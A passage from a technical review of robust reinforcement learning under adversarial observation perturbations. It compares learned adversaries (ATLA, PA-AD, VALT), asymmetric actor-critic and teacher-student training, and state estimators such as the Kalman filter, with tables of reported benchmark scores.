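In the formal version, the adversary receives a large penalty for any observation outside B(s). In practice, the adversary's network outputs a perturbation Δ, and the program clips s + Δ to stay within the budget.

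The adversary has an easier task than the agent. It sees the true state, so it needs no memory to attack a memoryless agent, whereas an agent facing a fixed adversary has to solve a POMDP. If the agent has a memory, its reactions also depend on what that memory contains, so Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary an LSTM too when they attacked LSTM agents.

### Alternating training, step by step

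ATLA, short for "alternating training with learned adversaries", repeats four steps:

1. **Run the agent with the adversary frozen.** The adversary receives the true state s and outputs ŝ. The agent chooses its action from ŝ, while the reward and the next state depend on s.
2. **Update the agent.** PPO learns from records of the form (ŝ, a, r, ŝ′). The policy and the value network both take perturbed observations.
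3. **Run the adversary with the agent frozen.** This produces a new batch of records (s, Δ, −r, s′), which contain true states.
4. **Update the adversary.** PPO trains it on those records.

The agent therefore never receives a true state, and the adversary receives nothing else.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using true states to train the agent's policy and its advantage function, which estimates how much better an action was than the policy's average. This made performance worse, probably because such updates correct the wrong response. Suppose the pole leans right, but the adversary makes the observation show a left lean, so the agent pushes left and drops the pole. An update based on the true state discourages pushing left when the input shows a right lean, which the agent already avoids. It doesn't correct the agent's response to an observed left lean, which caused the fall.

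They give this result in one sentence, without figures. They also changed the policy and the advantage function together, so the result doesn't show which change caused the damage.

### Adversary, memory and smoothing

The table gives the lowest average reward across all tests in the 2021 paper. Each row adds different components to PPO.

| Added to PPO | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
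| Nothing | 636 | 1086 | −660 | −872 |
| Critic-based attacks in training | 291 | 733 | 447 | −672 |
| Learned adversary | 976 | 2213 | 2170 | 33 |
| Memory | 784 | 1259 | −886 | −513 |
| Smoothing | 1076 | 2908 | 3028 | 2511 |
| Memory and learned adversary | 1224 | 3219 | 2485 | 716 |
| Memory, learned adversary and smoothing | 1772 | 3239 | 4806 | 3765 |

The learned adversary did better than critic-based attacks on all four tasks with the same type of memoryless network. This supports the idea that earlier adversarial training failed partly because its attacks were weak.

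On Ant, an agent with memory alone scored −513 under attack, and one with memory that was also trained against an adversary scored 716. Both scores are poor for agents that earned more than 5,600 without an attack. Adding smoothing raised the score to 3,765. Smoothing alone reached 2,511, so it accounts for most of the improvement on this task. On Walker2d, smoothing added only 20 points once the agent had memory and was trained against an adversary.

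The table has no agent with memory and smoothing but no adversary, so it can't show what the adversary adds to the other two. Nakanishi and colleagues later tested this combination with their Robust-PPO agents, which had an LSTM and the smoothing penalty. Adding an adversary raised the worst-case reward from 1528 to 1806 on Hopper and from 2839 to 3504 on HalfCheetah, but lowered it from 3196 to 2408 on Ant. Training with the adversary also took twice as many simulator steps. On Walker2d, their ATLA agent had no smoothing penalty but still scored 2359, compared with 281 for Robust-PPO.

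### An adversary for images

An adversary for a video game has to choose a change for every pixel, so it has far too many possible actions to explore. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, simplify the problem by observing that a perturbed image matters only if it changes the agent's action probabilities. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so there are far fewer ways to change the agent's behaviour than to change the image.

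In their method, PA-AD, the learned part of the adversary is the director and the gradient search is the actor. The director sees the true state and names the action â that the agent should take. The actor then searches B(s) for the image that most favours this action:

ŝ = argmax over ŝ in B(s) of [ π(â | ŝ) − max over a ≠ â of π(a | ŝ) ]

If the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, the director instead chooses a direction for shifting the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far in that direction as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues proved that limiting the adversary to these maximal shifts does not weaken its strongest attack. This result holds only if the actor finds the largest shift exactly, but the usual implementation takes a single gradient step.

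The actor needs the policy's gradients, which a developer has but an outside attacker may not. On Pong, a PA-AD adversary with a budget of 0.0002 of the pixel range made a DQN agent lose every game 0–21. An end-to-end adversary, which has to produce the whole perturbation, left the agent's score at 20 after the same amount of training. This budget is about a twentieth of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, which is too small for the image to represent, so the attacker would have to alter the numbers that enter the network.

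PA-AD is also easier to tune. Sun and colleagues tried 216 settings for each type of adversary on Walker2d. Only one end-to-end adversary reduced the agent's reward to between 1000 and 2000, and most left it above 4000. About a fifth of the PA-AD adversaries reduced it to below 2000. Tuning matters in alternating training because a badly tuned adversary gives the agent little to learn from.

PA-ATLA is alternating training with a PA-AD adversary. The table compares it with the strongest version of ATLA, which has memory and smoothing.

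| Task | ATLA, end-to-end attack | ATLA, PA-AD attack | PA-ATLA, end-to-end attack | PA-ATLA, PA-AD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1772 | 1232 | 1529 | 2521 |
| Walker2d | 3663 | 1224 | 3450 | 2248 |
| HalfCheetah | 5058 | 2576 | 4872 | 3840 |
| Ant | 3765 | 220 | 3694 | 2986 |

On every task, ATLA and PA-ATLA each resisted the type of adversary it had trained against better than the other did. ATLA led by at most 243 points against end-to-end attacks, while PA-ATLA always led by more than 1,000 against PA-AD.

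PA-ATLA's advantage over ATLA mostly disappeared in later tests by Nakanishi and colleagues. PA-ATLA had a lower worst-case reward on three of the four tasks, and their ATLA agent kept a reward of 2408 on Ant, far above the 220 in the table.

On images, training against a learned adversary had a small advantage over smoothing at the usual attack budget and a larger one at three times that budget. Sun and colleagues trained agents to play BankHeist with A2C, an algorithm similar to PPO. Under a PA-AD attack that could change each pixel by up to 1/255, the PA-ATLA agent scored 862, a smoothed agent 836 and an undefended agent 436. At 3/255, the scores were 757, 644 and 284.

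### Finding the adversary in the agent's own critic

Training the agent and the adversary in alternation requires separate experience for each. It also works poorly with a replay buffer, because the adversary's stored experience records how one version of the agent reacted and becomes outdated as the agent changes.

Nakanishi and colleagues' method, VALT (virtual alternative training), avoids both problems by deriving the adversary from SAC's critic. Every point the agent loses is a point the adversary gains, so the value to the adversary of showing ŝ in state s is

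Q_adv(s, ŝ) = −Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a)

The agent's critic already provides Q, so the program can search for the most damaging observation without a second critic or extra simulator steps.

This works only if Q takes later attacks into account. VALT therefore trains the critic towards the reward plus γ times the average of Q(s′, a′), where the adversary perturbs s′ and the policy chooses a′ from the perturbed version. (SAC's bonus for random actions is left out here for simplicity.)

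The method has two versions. VALT-EPS finds a bad observation with two gradient steps and mixes it with uniform noise. The weight on the bad observation rises from 0 to 1 during training. VALT-SOFT trains a network to show each observation with probability proportional to

exp(−V(s, ŝ) / τ)

Here V(s, ŝ) is the agent's expected return if it reacts to ŝ in state s, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the adversary favours damaging observations. If two observations lead to returns of 10 and 6, the adversary shows the worse one 98 percent of the time when τ is 1, 73 percent when τ is 4, and about 50 percent when τ is 1000.

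VALT stores true states and gives them to the critic, but it updates the policy on perturbed observations and accounts for the adversary in the critic's target. Nakanishi and colleagues tested both uses of the adversary on Ant. Training collapsed when they updated the policy on true states instead. Without smoothing, the reward under no attack fell from 6251 to 3 for VALT-EPS and from 3293 to 993 for VALT-SOFT. Ignoring the adversary in the critic's target did much less damage. With smoothing, it lowered the worst-case reward from 1487 to 1155 for VALT-EPS and from 2757 to 1398 for VALT-SOFT.

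This suggests that the harm Zhang and colleagues saw came mainly from updating the policy on true states, since VALT's critic uses them successfully.

The theory behind VALT is only partly sound. The critic's updates provably converge for a fixed policy. Nakanishi and colleagues offer a proof that updating the policy against a fixed adversary never lowers the policy's value in any state. But that proof assumes the policy can set its action probabilities separately for each true state, which is impossible when the adversary makes two states look the same.

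### Results and training costs

For comparison, Nakanishi and colleagues also built SAC-PPO, which alternates between training a SAC agent and a PPO adversary. On Ant, its adversary uses the PA-AD design. The table gives each agent's lowest average reward across all tests. The last column gives the better result from Robust-PPO and Robust-SAC, which use smoothing without an adversary. Most of the other agents use smoothing too.

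| Task | ATLA | PA-ATLA | SAC-PPO | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT | No adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1806 | 1020 | 3198 | 3212 | 2986 | 2947 |
| Walker2d | 2359 | 1625 | 1343 | 3442 | 4981 | 5180 |
| HalfCheetah | 3504 | 3235 | 1823 | 4647 | 3584 | 2839 |
| Ant | 2408 | 2700 | −354 | 1487 | 2757 | 3196 |

VALT clearly wins only on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, plain SAC already scored 2979, which left little room for improvement. On Walker2d, Robust-SAC's lead over VALT-SOFT is much smaller than the variation between episodes.

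Robust-PPO leads on Ant partly because the two methods were tested differently. VALT-SOFT's score of 2757 comes from a gradient attack through its Q-function, which PPO doesn't have. The attack requires access to the Q-function, which the agent doesn't need once deployed. VALT-SOFT's lowest score in the other tests was 3088.

VALT used between 0.5 and 3 million simulator steps, depending on the task, compared with 5.5 to 13 million for SAC-PPO and 10 to 20 million for ATLA. The reduction in computing time is smaller because VALT does more computation per step. On Ant, VALT-SOFT trained for 31 hours, SAC-PPO for 48, Robust-SAC for 23 and plain SAC for 13.

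### Mixing clean and perturbed action choices

VALT always updates the policy on perturbed observations, but the agent can act on either true or perturbed ones while it collects data. A strong adversary can keep an untrained agent from ever reaching situations where it would earn a reward. Nakanishi and colleagues report that on Ant, acting only on perturbed observations broke VALT-SOFT's training by making the agent too pessimistic. They found that acting on an even mix of true and perturbed observations generally worked well.

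Their appendix gives a less clear-cut picture. The table shows results for the median agent on Ant.

| Action choices during data collection | No attack | Lowest across tests |
|---|---|---|
| All clean | 6062 | 40 |
| Half clean, half perturbed | 6719 | 2757 |
| All perturbed | 6069 | 2908 |
| All perturbed, adversary grows stronger | 6420 | 3022 |

The median agent that acted only on perturbed observations was slightly more robust than the median agent trained on the mixture. However, three of the eight training runs with only perturbed observations got stuck in poor behaviour, compared with the usual two. One extra failed run is weak evidence that the mixture is more reliable.

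The evidence against acting only on true states during training is much stronger. The agent that did so scored 40 in the worst case, even though its policy updates used perturbed observations. It had never experienced the situations that result from acting on those observations.

In the last row, τ starts at 1000 and falls to 4, so the adversary begins as almost uniform noise. All eight runs trained stably with this schedule. NoisyAgent's curriculum also increased the noise gradually, though it kept some clean attempts throughout.

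### Why an equilibrium is hard to reach

Alternating training aims for an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the adversary can do better by changing its policy alone, but it doesn't always reach one. Suppose the adversary can swap the reports of two states that call for opposite actions. If the agent trusts the reports, the adversary learns to swap them. The agent then learns to do the opposite of what the reports suggest, so the adversary stops swapping them and the agent returns to trusting them. If neither side has a memory, the equilibrium is for both to choose at random, but training either side fully against the other's current policy leads away from it.

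Zhang and colleagues say that ATLA's training converged reliably on all four tasks, but the Ant agent can't have been at an equilibrium, where no allowed attack does more damage than the training adversary. End-to-end adversaries, the type ATLA trains against, left that agent with a reward of 3765, but PA-AD reduced it to 220.

On Walker2d, the agent's reward under the Robust Sarsa attack fell from 1744 after 40 percent of training to 739 after 60 percent, then rose to 3239 by the end.

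Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that SAC-PPO does worse than VALT because an exact equilibrium requires a delicate balance between the agent and the adversary. VALT's softer adversary picks more damaging observations more often but doesn't always pick the worst, so small changes in the agent don't cause sudden changes in the adversary. This is plausible for VALT-SOFT, but it can't be the whole explanation, because VALT-EPS always uses the worst observation it can find by the end of training and still did better than SAC-PPO on every task.

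Keeping old opponents is another way to prevent endless cycles. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) uses policy-space response oracles, a method for approximately solving large games. The method keeps a growing collection of agents and adversaries, calculates how often each side should use each of its policies, and trains new policies against the other side's mixture. An agent that faces both swapped and accurate reports gains nothing by switching completely from one response to the other. The drawback is that training so many policies takes a lot of computation.

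A simpler option is to freeze the adversary. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) uses a fixed adversary to perturb a fraction of each training batch and adds a smoothing penalty to the loss. The released agent is the version that scores highest on separate attacked tests, which may not be the one with the highest clean reward. Freezing the adversary keeps it from changing as the agent learns, but the agent may learn defences that work only against that adversary.

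### The cost in natural reward

Robust training reduced attack-free reward the most on HalfCheetah, where plain SAC earned 10,985, SAC-PPO 7487 and VALT-EPS 6027. Under the worst attack for each agent, plain SAC fell to −51, while VALT-EPS kept 4647. If every episode has either no attack or that worst attack, VALT-EPS has the higher average reward only when attacks affect more than 51 percent of episodes. A developer who mainly wants to avoid very bad episodes might still prefer VALT-EPS even if attacks are rare. As with smoothing, the loss of reward isn't worthwhile if the only threat is uniform noise, under which VALT-EPS earned 5900, less than plain SAC.

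Varying the share of actions chosen from perturbed observations during data collection gives some control over the trade-off between unattacked and worst-case scores. On HalfCheetah, VALT-SOFT without smoothing scored 9083 under no attack and 1290 in the worst case when it collected data using only true states. When it chose half of its actions from perturbed observations, it scored 7782 and 2660. When it chose all of them that way, it scored 6100 and 3329.

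On the other three tasks, both versions of VALT earned at least 95 percent of plain SAC's reward when there was no attack.

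## Can true states be used in training if the deployed policy never sees them?

A simulator's true states can help training even if the deployed policy never receives them. VALT's critic used them successfully while its policy received perturbed observations, although ATLA trained worse when true states entered both its policy updates and its advantage function. Researchers mainly use true states in two ways. In asymmetric actor-critic methods, the critic receives the true state and the policy receives observations. In teacher-student training, a student policy that receives only observations learns to imitate a teacher policy trained on true states. Neither approach requires the deployed agent to reconstruct the true state. Both often work well, but a teacher can pass on behaviour that is safe only for an agent with access to the true state.

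### The two updates

*Attention-Privileged Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets out the asymmetric version of DDPG. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives the observation o′, the critic moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ Q(s′, π(o′))

and the policy then changes so as to raise Q(s, π(o)). As in VALT, the critic scores true states, but the policy chooses the next action from an observation.

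Teacher-student training, also called distillation, starts with ordinary reinforcement learning on true states, which produces a teacher π_T. The student π then learns to minimise the cross-entropy

−Σₐ π_T(a | s) log π(a | o)

averaged over many situations. This is small when the student gives high probability to the actions the teacher would choose. In behaviour cloning, the situations come from the teacher's own episodes. In DAgger, the student acts and the teacher labels each situation with the action it would have taken, so the student also learns what to do after its own mistakes.

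In the table, "perturbed" means that an input matches deployment.

| Method | Choosing actions | Policy's input in its update | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-only critic | perturbed | perturbed | critic sees the true state |
| History-state critic | perturbed | perturbed | critic sees the true state and past observations and actions |
| Behaviour cloning | true, because the teacher acts | perturbed | teacher sees the true state |
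| DAgger | perturbed | perturbed | teacher sees the true state |

### What a state-only critic misses

A policy with memory can behave differently in the same true state, depending on what it has observed. A critic that receives only the state can't distinguish these cases. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) analyses this problem and reports experiments on tasks such as Heaven-Hell. In that task, the agent reaches a fork where one exit gives a reward of 1 and the other −1. A priest at the end of a third corridor can reveal which is which.

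Suppose the agent visits the priest before one in twenty arrivals at the fork. Ignoring discounting, an informed agent earns 1 and an uninformed agent averages 0, so a state-only critic values the fork at 0.05 in both cases. Because the critic learns the value of each step from the next, it treats the trip to the priest as leading to a position worth 0.05, when that position is worth 1 to an informed agent. The agent therefore has little incentive to make the trip, and informed arrivals stay rare.

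Often there isn't even a correct value for the critic to learn. The mix of histories that lead to a state can depend on how far the episode has run, so a single V(s) generally doesn't exist for a policy with memory. Baisero and Amato's repair is to give the critic the history h of observations and actions as well as the state. The policy update then uses

δ = r + γ V(h′, s′) − V(h, s)

in the step δ ∇ log π(a | h), which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. They proved that V(h, s), averaged over the true states that are possible given h, equals the value of the history alone. The update therefore points in the right direction on average.

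A comparison of critics on eight navigation tasks used 20 training runs per setting. The state-only critic was competitive on one task. On the others it failed, settled on a worse policy or became unstable. Only the history-state critic solved either version of Heaven-Hell.

For a policy without memory, the problem is milder than the theory may suggest. Baisero and Amato show that V(s) can still be biased, because it averages over all the observations s could have produced, while the agent acted on just one. But if the perturbation depends only on the present state, then the state and action fix the probabilities of everything that follows, so r + γV(s′) is correct on average. The update also subtracts V(s), which may be wrong, but the error is the same for every action and so doesn't favour any of them. A memoryless agent facing a fixed, memoryless adversary can therefore safely learn from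 an accurate state-only critic.

An unbiased critic doesn't guarantee fast learning. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that a basic asymmetric actor-critic algorithm can need more than polynomially many samples, even with a history-state critic and fairly informative observations. History-state critics can also make updates noisier, although *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that these critics usually did best on the more complex or less observable tasks.

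### Reusing the policy's memory

A history-state critic normally needs its own recurrent network to summarise the history. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, 2026) proved that the critic can use the policy's memory instead. The policy chooses its actions based on that memory, so the memory and the true state together determine the probabilities of everything that happens next. The memory alone would not be enough, because it may be compatible with several true states.

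The experiments used a simulated drone that chases another drone using a camera, with 20 training runs per critic. The critic that reused the policy's memory learned faster than the history-state critic and did at least as well in the end. A state-only critic was about as good in an open arena, but slightly worse in an arena with a wall that could hide the other drone. The bias of a state-only critic may therefore matter little when the observations reveal most of the state.

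A fourth critic received the state, the current image and the previous action, and the agent trained with it never learned to catch the other drone. Louette and colleagues attribute this to the critic's lack of history, but that can't be the whole reason, because the state-only critic also lacked the history and learned well. The extra image input may have made the fourth critic harder to train.

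### Which true information helps a critic?

The critic doesn't need the whole state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) proves that a critic with the history can also receive any signal that depends on the state without biasing the policy update. The signal could be one coordinate of the state or the action a teacher would choose.

The choice of extra information the critic receives can matter a great deal. In one task, the agent balances a pole on a cart but observes only positions and angles, not speeds. After two million steps, it scored 0.06 when the critic received no extra information, 0.17 when the critic received the cart's speed, 0.58 with the pole's rotational speed, and 0.57 with the full state. The policy never received any of these speeds. In a card-counting task, however, the full state lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.75.

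Ebi and colleagues propose two tests for choosing a signal. The first predicts both the return and the signal from the history and action, then checks whether the prediction errors are related. If they are, the signal contains information about the return that the history lacks. This test can be run before the main training, using episodes from a random policy. The second test trains critics with and without the signal and measures how much the signal reduces the squared error of the predicted return.

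They tried both on an artificial problem whose states have five features. The policy received features 1 and 2, while the reward depended almost entirely on features 4 and 5. The table gives the sum of test returns over training and the average p-value from the second test, where a low value means the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Features the critic sees besides the history | p-value | Summed return (thousands) |
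|---|---|---|
| None | – | 106 |
| 1, 2 | 0.80 | 107 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.04 | 108 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.01 | 107 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0.003 | 123 |
| All five | 0.07 | 119 |

Only the critics that saw both reward features clearly helped the policy. Two other signals passed the test but barely changed the return, so better predictions don't always produce a better policy. Features 1, 2, 4 and 5 did better than the full state, but the difference is too small to be reliable because the standard deviations across the ten runs were about 18,000.

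Ebi and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to the policy's observations at two levels. The ranking of the signals hardly changed, and the signals that contained feature 4 became somewhat more useful for prediction at the higher noise level. This makes sense because a noisy history contains less information about the true state.

The noisy tests also include a critic that sees the exact values of features 1 and 2, which the policy sees with noise. These exact values did not detectably improve prediction, even at the higher noise level (p = 0.46). But features 1 and 2 have almost no effect on the reward in these tests, so the result is weak evidence about tasks where noisy readings, such as the angle of a pole, matter. The tests also measure only how well signals predict returns, not how well the resulting policies act.

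### What a student copies from its teacher

A critic with true states still judges the actions that the policy takes on its own observations. A teacher recommends actions that suit the teacher's observations, and these may be unwise for the student. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between teacher and student the imitation gap. They proved that a student that minimises the cross-entropy perfectly learns the teacher's average behaviour over all the states that look the same to the student:

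π(a | o) = E[π_T(a | s) | o]

In their example, an agent faces four doors. The first always gives a reward of 1 and opens with a fixed code that the agent can learn by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their positions change every episode. The teacher sees where the good door is and opens it, earning 2. The student can't tell these three doors apart, so it learns to pick one at random and averages (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −0.67. The student would do best to enter the code, but the teacher never demonstrates this.

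The same thing happens with safety margins. In the bridge example, the teacher takes the narrow bridge, and a student that copies this choice averages 2 instead of the 6 it could average on the wide one. More demonstrations won't help, because the teacher never has a reason to take the wide bridge. Likewise, a teacher in Heaven-Hell has no reason to visit the priest.

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, combines imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning:

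loss = w · (imitation loss) + (1 − w) · (reinforcement learning loss)

An auxiliary network tries to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations. The imitation weight w is close to 1 where the prediction succeeds, so the student imitates the teacher, and close to 0 where it fails, so the student learns from reward. In the reported results across thirteen tasks, this method did better than imitation, reinforcement learning, and fixed combinations of the two.

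ADVISOR bases the weight it gives to imitation on how well the student can copy the teacher's action. This suits the doors, where the student can't predict the teacher's choice. It suits the bridges less well, because the teacher takes the narrow bridge every time, so the student can predict that choice perfectly and keeps imitating it whether or not it should.

### When imitation is enough

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, asked when a student can match an agent that learns by reinforcement learning from observations alone. In their theoretical model, each observation identifies the true state with probability 1 − δ. With probability δ, it comes from an arbitrary distribution that may depend on the state. They measure the student's uncertainty by the decodability error, which is the average of

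1 − (probability of the most likely true state, given the history)

The student's loss relative to the teacher is at most twice the sum of this error over the episode, plus a term for mistakes in the student's belief about the state.

Whether the uncertainty fades depends on the environment's dynamics. If the next state follows with certainty from the present state and action, each good observation narrows down the state and nothing spreads the possibilities out again. For this case, Song and colleagues proved that a version of DAgger with unlimited data loses at most

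O(δ) + 2H√S · (8δ)^(L/2)

where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and L the number of recent observations the student sees. The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1. The second term shrinks quickly as L grows, but it can start out very large. With 100 steps, 100 states and δ = 0.01, it is about 45 for three observations, which is no guarantee at all, and 0.007 for ten.

If the dynamics are random, a longer history may not help. Song, in a talk also titled *To Distill or Decide?*, gives an example with two states, where a coin flip picks the next state and the agent must choose the action that matches the state. Suppose each correct choice earns one point and one reading in ten is wrong (δ = 0.1). Over 100 steps, the teacher earns 100 points, and an agent that always follows its reading averages 90. A student that learns the teacher's average behaviour goes against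 its reading 10 percent of the time. It is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so it averages 82.

A student that always took the teacher's most likely action would also average 90 here, so part of this loss comes from copying the teacher's action probabilities. The general theorem is instead that, for some random environments, no policy that acts on observations can closely reproduce the teacher's behaviour over a long episode, however many observations it remembers.

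### Locomotion experiments

Song and colleagues tested these ideas on a simulated two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid. The teacher saw the exact state, while the student usually saw the last three camera images, which left out much of the state. A network that predicted the state from recent images had a squared error of 0.006 for an elbow angle but 0.82 for an ankle's rotation speed, on a scale where always guessing the average would score about 1.

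With deterministic dynamics, DAgger gave the best final performance on all three bodies and took less computing time than reinforcement learning on images, even counting the time to train the teacher. Behaviour cloning was competitive on the walker but did worse on the dog and the humanoid. The full theoretical guarantee is unlikely to explain these results, since it implies so little about three observations, but the experiments support distillation when the dynamics are predictable.

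The researchers then added random noise to the motors of the dog and the humanoid, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3. Reinforcement learning outperformed DAgger at the higher noise levels, and its lead generally grew with the noise. Giving the agents more images sometimes helped reinforcement learning but didn't help DAgger. The researchers didn't include an asymmetric actor-critic method in the comparison, so it doesn't show whether giving the critic true states would have worked better than either method.

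### A teacher that is easier to imitate

Song and colleagues trained teachers with motor noise of 0.1 to 0.5, then distilled each into a student in an environment with noise of 0.2. Some teachers trained with more noise than this produced better students than the one trained at 0.2. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog.

Their explanation is that more noise makes the teacher smoother. If the teacher acts similarly in two similar states, confusing them does little harm. An agent with unreliable motors has to choose actions that still work when executed slightly wrong, which can favour the same action across neighbouring states. In the bridge example, a teacher that can't steer precisely might fall off the narrow bridge too, and would then learn to take the wide one.

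The measurements fit this explanation. The 0.2 teacher's actions were harder to predict from images than those of some noisier teachers, and the more predictable teachers generally produced better students. The benefit disappeared when the student's environment had no motor noise. Too much noise in the teacher's training could also produce worse students, because it can rule out actions they could have carried out safely.

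This finding complicates the idea of matched training, because the best conditions for training the teacher did not match deployment, even though the student's observations did. The evidence comes from two simulated bodies and one level of deployment noise, and Song and colleagues treat it as a proof of concept.

### Do these results cover an adversary?

The proofs about critics cover an adversary with a fixed strategy, because the agent then faces a POMDP. Ebi and colleagues' version holds even if the adversary has memory the critic can't see. The proofs don't cover an adversary that learns during training, since the critic's values become outdated whenever the adversary changes. Another limitation is that an unbiased update improves the policy only against the perturbations used in training.

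Song and colleagues' model covers a fixed attacker who can replace a random fraction δ of the observations, but it doesn't generally cover an adversary who can alter every observation slightly. Their experiments, like those on drones and navigation, include no adversary. VALT is still the best evidence for a true-state critic under attack.

*Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) tests teacher-student training against gradient attacks on Atari games. Its method, RS-DQN, trains a Q-network in the usual way and a student network alongside it. The student sees an attacked image ŝ and learns to choose the action that the Q-network ranks highest for the true image s. The student also plays the training games and is the network that the developer deploys.

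Each pair of scores below gives the result without an attack, then under a four-step gradient attack. The agents in the last column also faced a one-step attack while playing their training games.

| Game | Agent | No attack during training games | Attack during training games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | DQN | 33.0 / 0.0 | 21.7 / 22.5 |
| Freeway | RS-DQN | 29.3 / 27.9 | 32.9 / 32.5 |
| Bank Heist | DQN | 222 / 3 | 220 / 45 |
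| Bank Heist | RS-DQN | 113 / 121 | 239 / 191 |

When neither agent was attacked during its training games, the student was far more robust than DQN, but it lost half of its natural reward on Bank Heist. Attacking the student during those games removed that loss and made it even more robust. This is good evidence that a teacher can help against gradient attacks, but the tests did not include a learned adversary. *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes a related student that learns to keep the teacher's action under perturbation without training against a particular adversary.

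Both methods treat the teacher's action for the true state as correct, whatever the student sees. This is reasonable for Atari games with tiny pixel changes, but it would not teach the robot to take the wide bridge.

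## Can the agent recover the true state before it acts?

The remedies described so far all change the policy, but another approach changes its input. A separate program, called an estimator, infers the likely true state from the latest observation, and often from earlier observations and actions too. The policy then acts on that estimate. If the estimate were always exact, even a clean-trained policy would perform as well as it does on true states. Real estimates contain errors, and a clean-trained policy acts on each estimate as if it were exact.

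### A case where an estimator is enough

Control engineers solved one version of this problem long before deep reinforcement learning. Suppose the state x, the action u and the sensor reading y obey

x′ = Ax + Bu + noise

y = Cx + noise

where A, B and C are fixed matrices and the noise is Gaussian. The agent wants to keep the average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu low, which penalises both distance from the target and effort. This is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem.

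If the agent sees the true state x, its best action is u = −Kx, where K is a matrix calculated from A, B, Q and R. If it sees only noisy readings, its best action is u = −Kx̂, where K is the same matrix and x̂ is the estimate of x from a Kalman filter. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, call this the separation principle, because an engineer can design the controller and the estimator separately. Acting as though an estimate were exact is called certainty equivalence.

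A Kalman filter first predicts the state from its last estimate and the last action, then corrects the prediction with the new reading. For a single number the correction is

estimate = prediction + P / (P + V) · (reading − prediction)

where P is the variance of the prediction's error and V the variance of the sensor's. Suppose the filter predicts that the pole leans 2 degrees to the right, with P = 1, and the sensor reports a lean of 1 degree to the left, with V = 3. The filter moves a quarter of the way towards the reading and estimates a lean of 1.25 degrees to the right. The policy then pushes right, as it should.

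In an LQG problem, adding this filter to a controller designed for true states removes all of the mismatch loss, leaving only the unavoidable loss. This works partly because the agent's actions don't affect the size of the filter's errors, so the agent has no reason to act differently to get better estimates.

### Optimal but fragile

The filter's predictions depend on a model of the system, and the optimality result assumes that the model is exactly right. Without a filter, small modelling errors do little harm. According to Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design*, linear-quadratic control on true states is guaranteed to keep the system stable if the motor has at least half its expected strength, and to tolerate a phase shift (a kind of delay) of up to 60 degrees.

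*Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that an LQG regulator has no guaranteed stability margins when it acts on a Kalman filter's estimate instead of the true state.

Doyle proved this with a system that has two state variables, one motor and one sensor. Let m be the motor's real strength divided by the strength in the filter's model, so m = 1 means that the model is right. Let f and d measure how strongly the controller and the filter react. The system can be stable only if

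d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

If d and f are both 34, the second condition fails when the motor is 0.09 percent stronger than expected, and the first fails when it is 2.8 percent weaker. The cost and noise level can be chosen to make d and f arbitrarily large, which makes the tolerated error arbitrarily small.

An error in motor strength changes the physics, not the observations, but it matters here because an estimator that relies on a model can turn a small model error into a large error in behaviour.

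Venkataraman and Seiler tested whether reinforcement learning would avoid the problem. They trained a controller with a small internal memory directly on noisy readings from a discrete-time version of Doyle's system, using gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points. The rewards and gradients were exact, as they would be with unlimited data, so a shortage of data can't explain the outcome.

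| Controller | Average cost | Range of motor strength that keeps the system stable |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter and optimal K | 137,300 | 98.0% to 100.07% |
| Best found by reinforcement learning | 148,800 | 96.3% to 101.1% |

The learned controller was almost as fragile as the optimal one, even though its training observations matched those in deployment. Matching the observations therefore doesn't protect an agent against errors in the physics. Randomly varying the motor's strength during training, by between 10 and 40 percent in either direction, did help. Larger variations produced wider margins but higher costs.

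### Averaging Q-values over a belief

Few tasks are linear with quadratic costs. A simple way to use a clean-trained Q-function elsewhere is QMDP, which comes from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. The agent keeps a belief b(s), the probability of each true state given everything it has observed and done, and chooses

a = argmaxₐ Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

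Unlike a single state estimate, QMDP accounts for the agent's current uncertainty. But Q(s, a) is the return of an agent that sees the true state from the next step onwards, so QMDP chooses actions as if all uncertainty will vanish after one step. It therefore never gives up reward to gain information about the state.

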